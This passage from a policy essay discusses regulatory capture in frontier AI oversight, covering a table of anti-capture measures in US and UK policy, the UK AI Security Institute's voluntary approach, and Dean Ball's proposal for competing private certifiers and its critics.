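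Officials may also fail to act on what they learn. The Fed and the FDIC knew of serious weaknesses at the two banks that failed in 2023. GAO wants rules that trigger early action when warning signs appear, which would leave less to the judgement of a sympathetic supervisor. Fed officials object that automatic penalties could backfire, for example by making a bank hoard the cash reserves it is supposed to use in a crisis. A rule that blocked a model's release after a bad test score could similarly encourage a developer to train for the test.

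A legal right to test would also let governments rotate testers and publish harsher findings with less fear of losing access. Companies could still withhold anything the law did not require them to share.

### What exists and what people have proposed

Governments have done most about information and least about unequal contact and unexamined beliefs.

| Measure | What it works on | Position in US and UK frontier AI policy, late 2026 |
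|---|---|---|
| Rotation of testers | Identity and relationships | No known requirement in either country |
| Cooling-off periods | Identity and relationships | General rules for former officials, none specific to AI |
| Funded advocate or tripartism | Unequal contact | Neither exists for frontier models |
| Devil's advocate | Unexamined beliefs | No known post in either country |
| Outside scientific review | Unexamined beliefs | Occasional expert groups and general science rules |
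| Compulsory disclosure | Information dependence | Law in California; a parliamentary committee has criticised its absence in the UK |
| Independent testing | Information dependence | Voluntary in both; a proposed UK clause would allow compulsory inspection |

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It plans to work out good practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards. This is sensible because developers know the most about what is practical. But it also means the first draft of any future British standard may come from officials and companies who have worked closely together for years, with few outsiders involved.

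*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei and colleagues, addresses more of the gaps in the table. It recommends more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for people who work on AI, stricter transparency and ethics rules, better access to policymaking for civil society, and procedural safeguards. The paper's interviews are better evidence of how companies influence policy than of whether these measures would work, since experts who have noticed a channel of influence do not necessarily know what would close it.

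### Whether private regulators would be harder to capture

Some critics expect industry to capture any central AI regulator and would prefer not to create one. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this case in the most detail. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, thinks that capture often arises "almost sociologically", through ordinary dealings between regulators and firms, and that regulators find it hard not to defer to companies on highly technical subjects. His account is very close to Kwak's theory.

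Ball worries at least as much about lobbying by other industries. AI threatens the work of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and a single powerful agency would give them one place to lobby. They might persuade it to require a licensed professional to review an AI system's advice. He also expects a government agency to be slow to adopt new technology and short of money. He points to the Commerce Department office that enforces chip export controls, which has bipartisan support but old computers and too little funding.

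Ball would instead have the government authorise and oversee several competing private bodies. A developer could choose to meet one body's standards and, in return, get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by its customers' misuse. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners could sue the criminal but generally not the developer. Ball mainly credits the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark with the idea that government need not have a monopoly on regulation.

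Others share his distrust of a central agency. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. That concern is reasonable, given how quickly CAISI reportedly lost a director. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the White House's voluntary pact with developers as a path to self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions open. Dickinson would leave more to courts and existing law, but Ball thinks judges and juries without expertise are poorly equipped to write the first standards for frontier AI.

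Private bodies, however, would face much the same pressures. Their staff would meet the same executives, read the same documents and perhaps hope for the same jobs. They would also need money, and the Council on Foreign Relations article compares developers paying their own evaluators to companies paying credit-rating agencies before 2008. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, banks paid examination fees only to state agencies, which were more lenient than federal supervisors. The gap in leniency was wider for larger banks, which paid higher fees, but they treat this only as suggestive evidence of capture.

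Competition among certifiers could make capture worse, because a developer that disliked a strict certifier could move to an easier one. Ball relies on government oversight to prevent this. The officials supervising the certifiers would have a narrower job than the regulator he wants to avoid, but they would be open to the same influences. Ball concedes that competition would reduce capture only imperfectly, and that the American and British institutes have, by most accounts, hired good people.

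The design of a private body can reduce these risks. FINRA, the brokers' regulator that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would copy, has more public governors than industry ones. But public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time, and the board can come to favour the industry without any change in its rules. The Council on Foreign Relations article therefore proposes that only money from outside the industry should fund decisions about what "safe" means, while developers could fund shared testing tools. Any body, public or private, would still need guaranteed access to models. Developers now grant testers access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.
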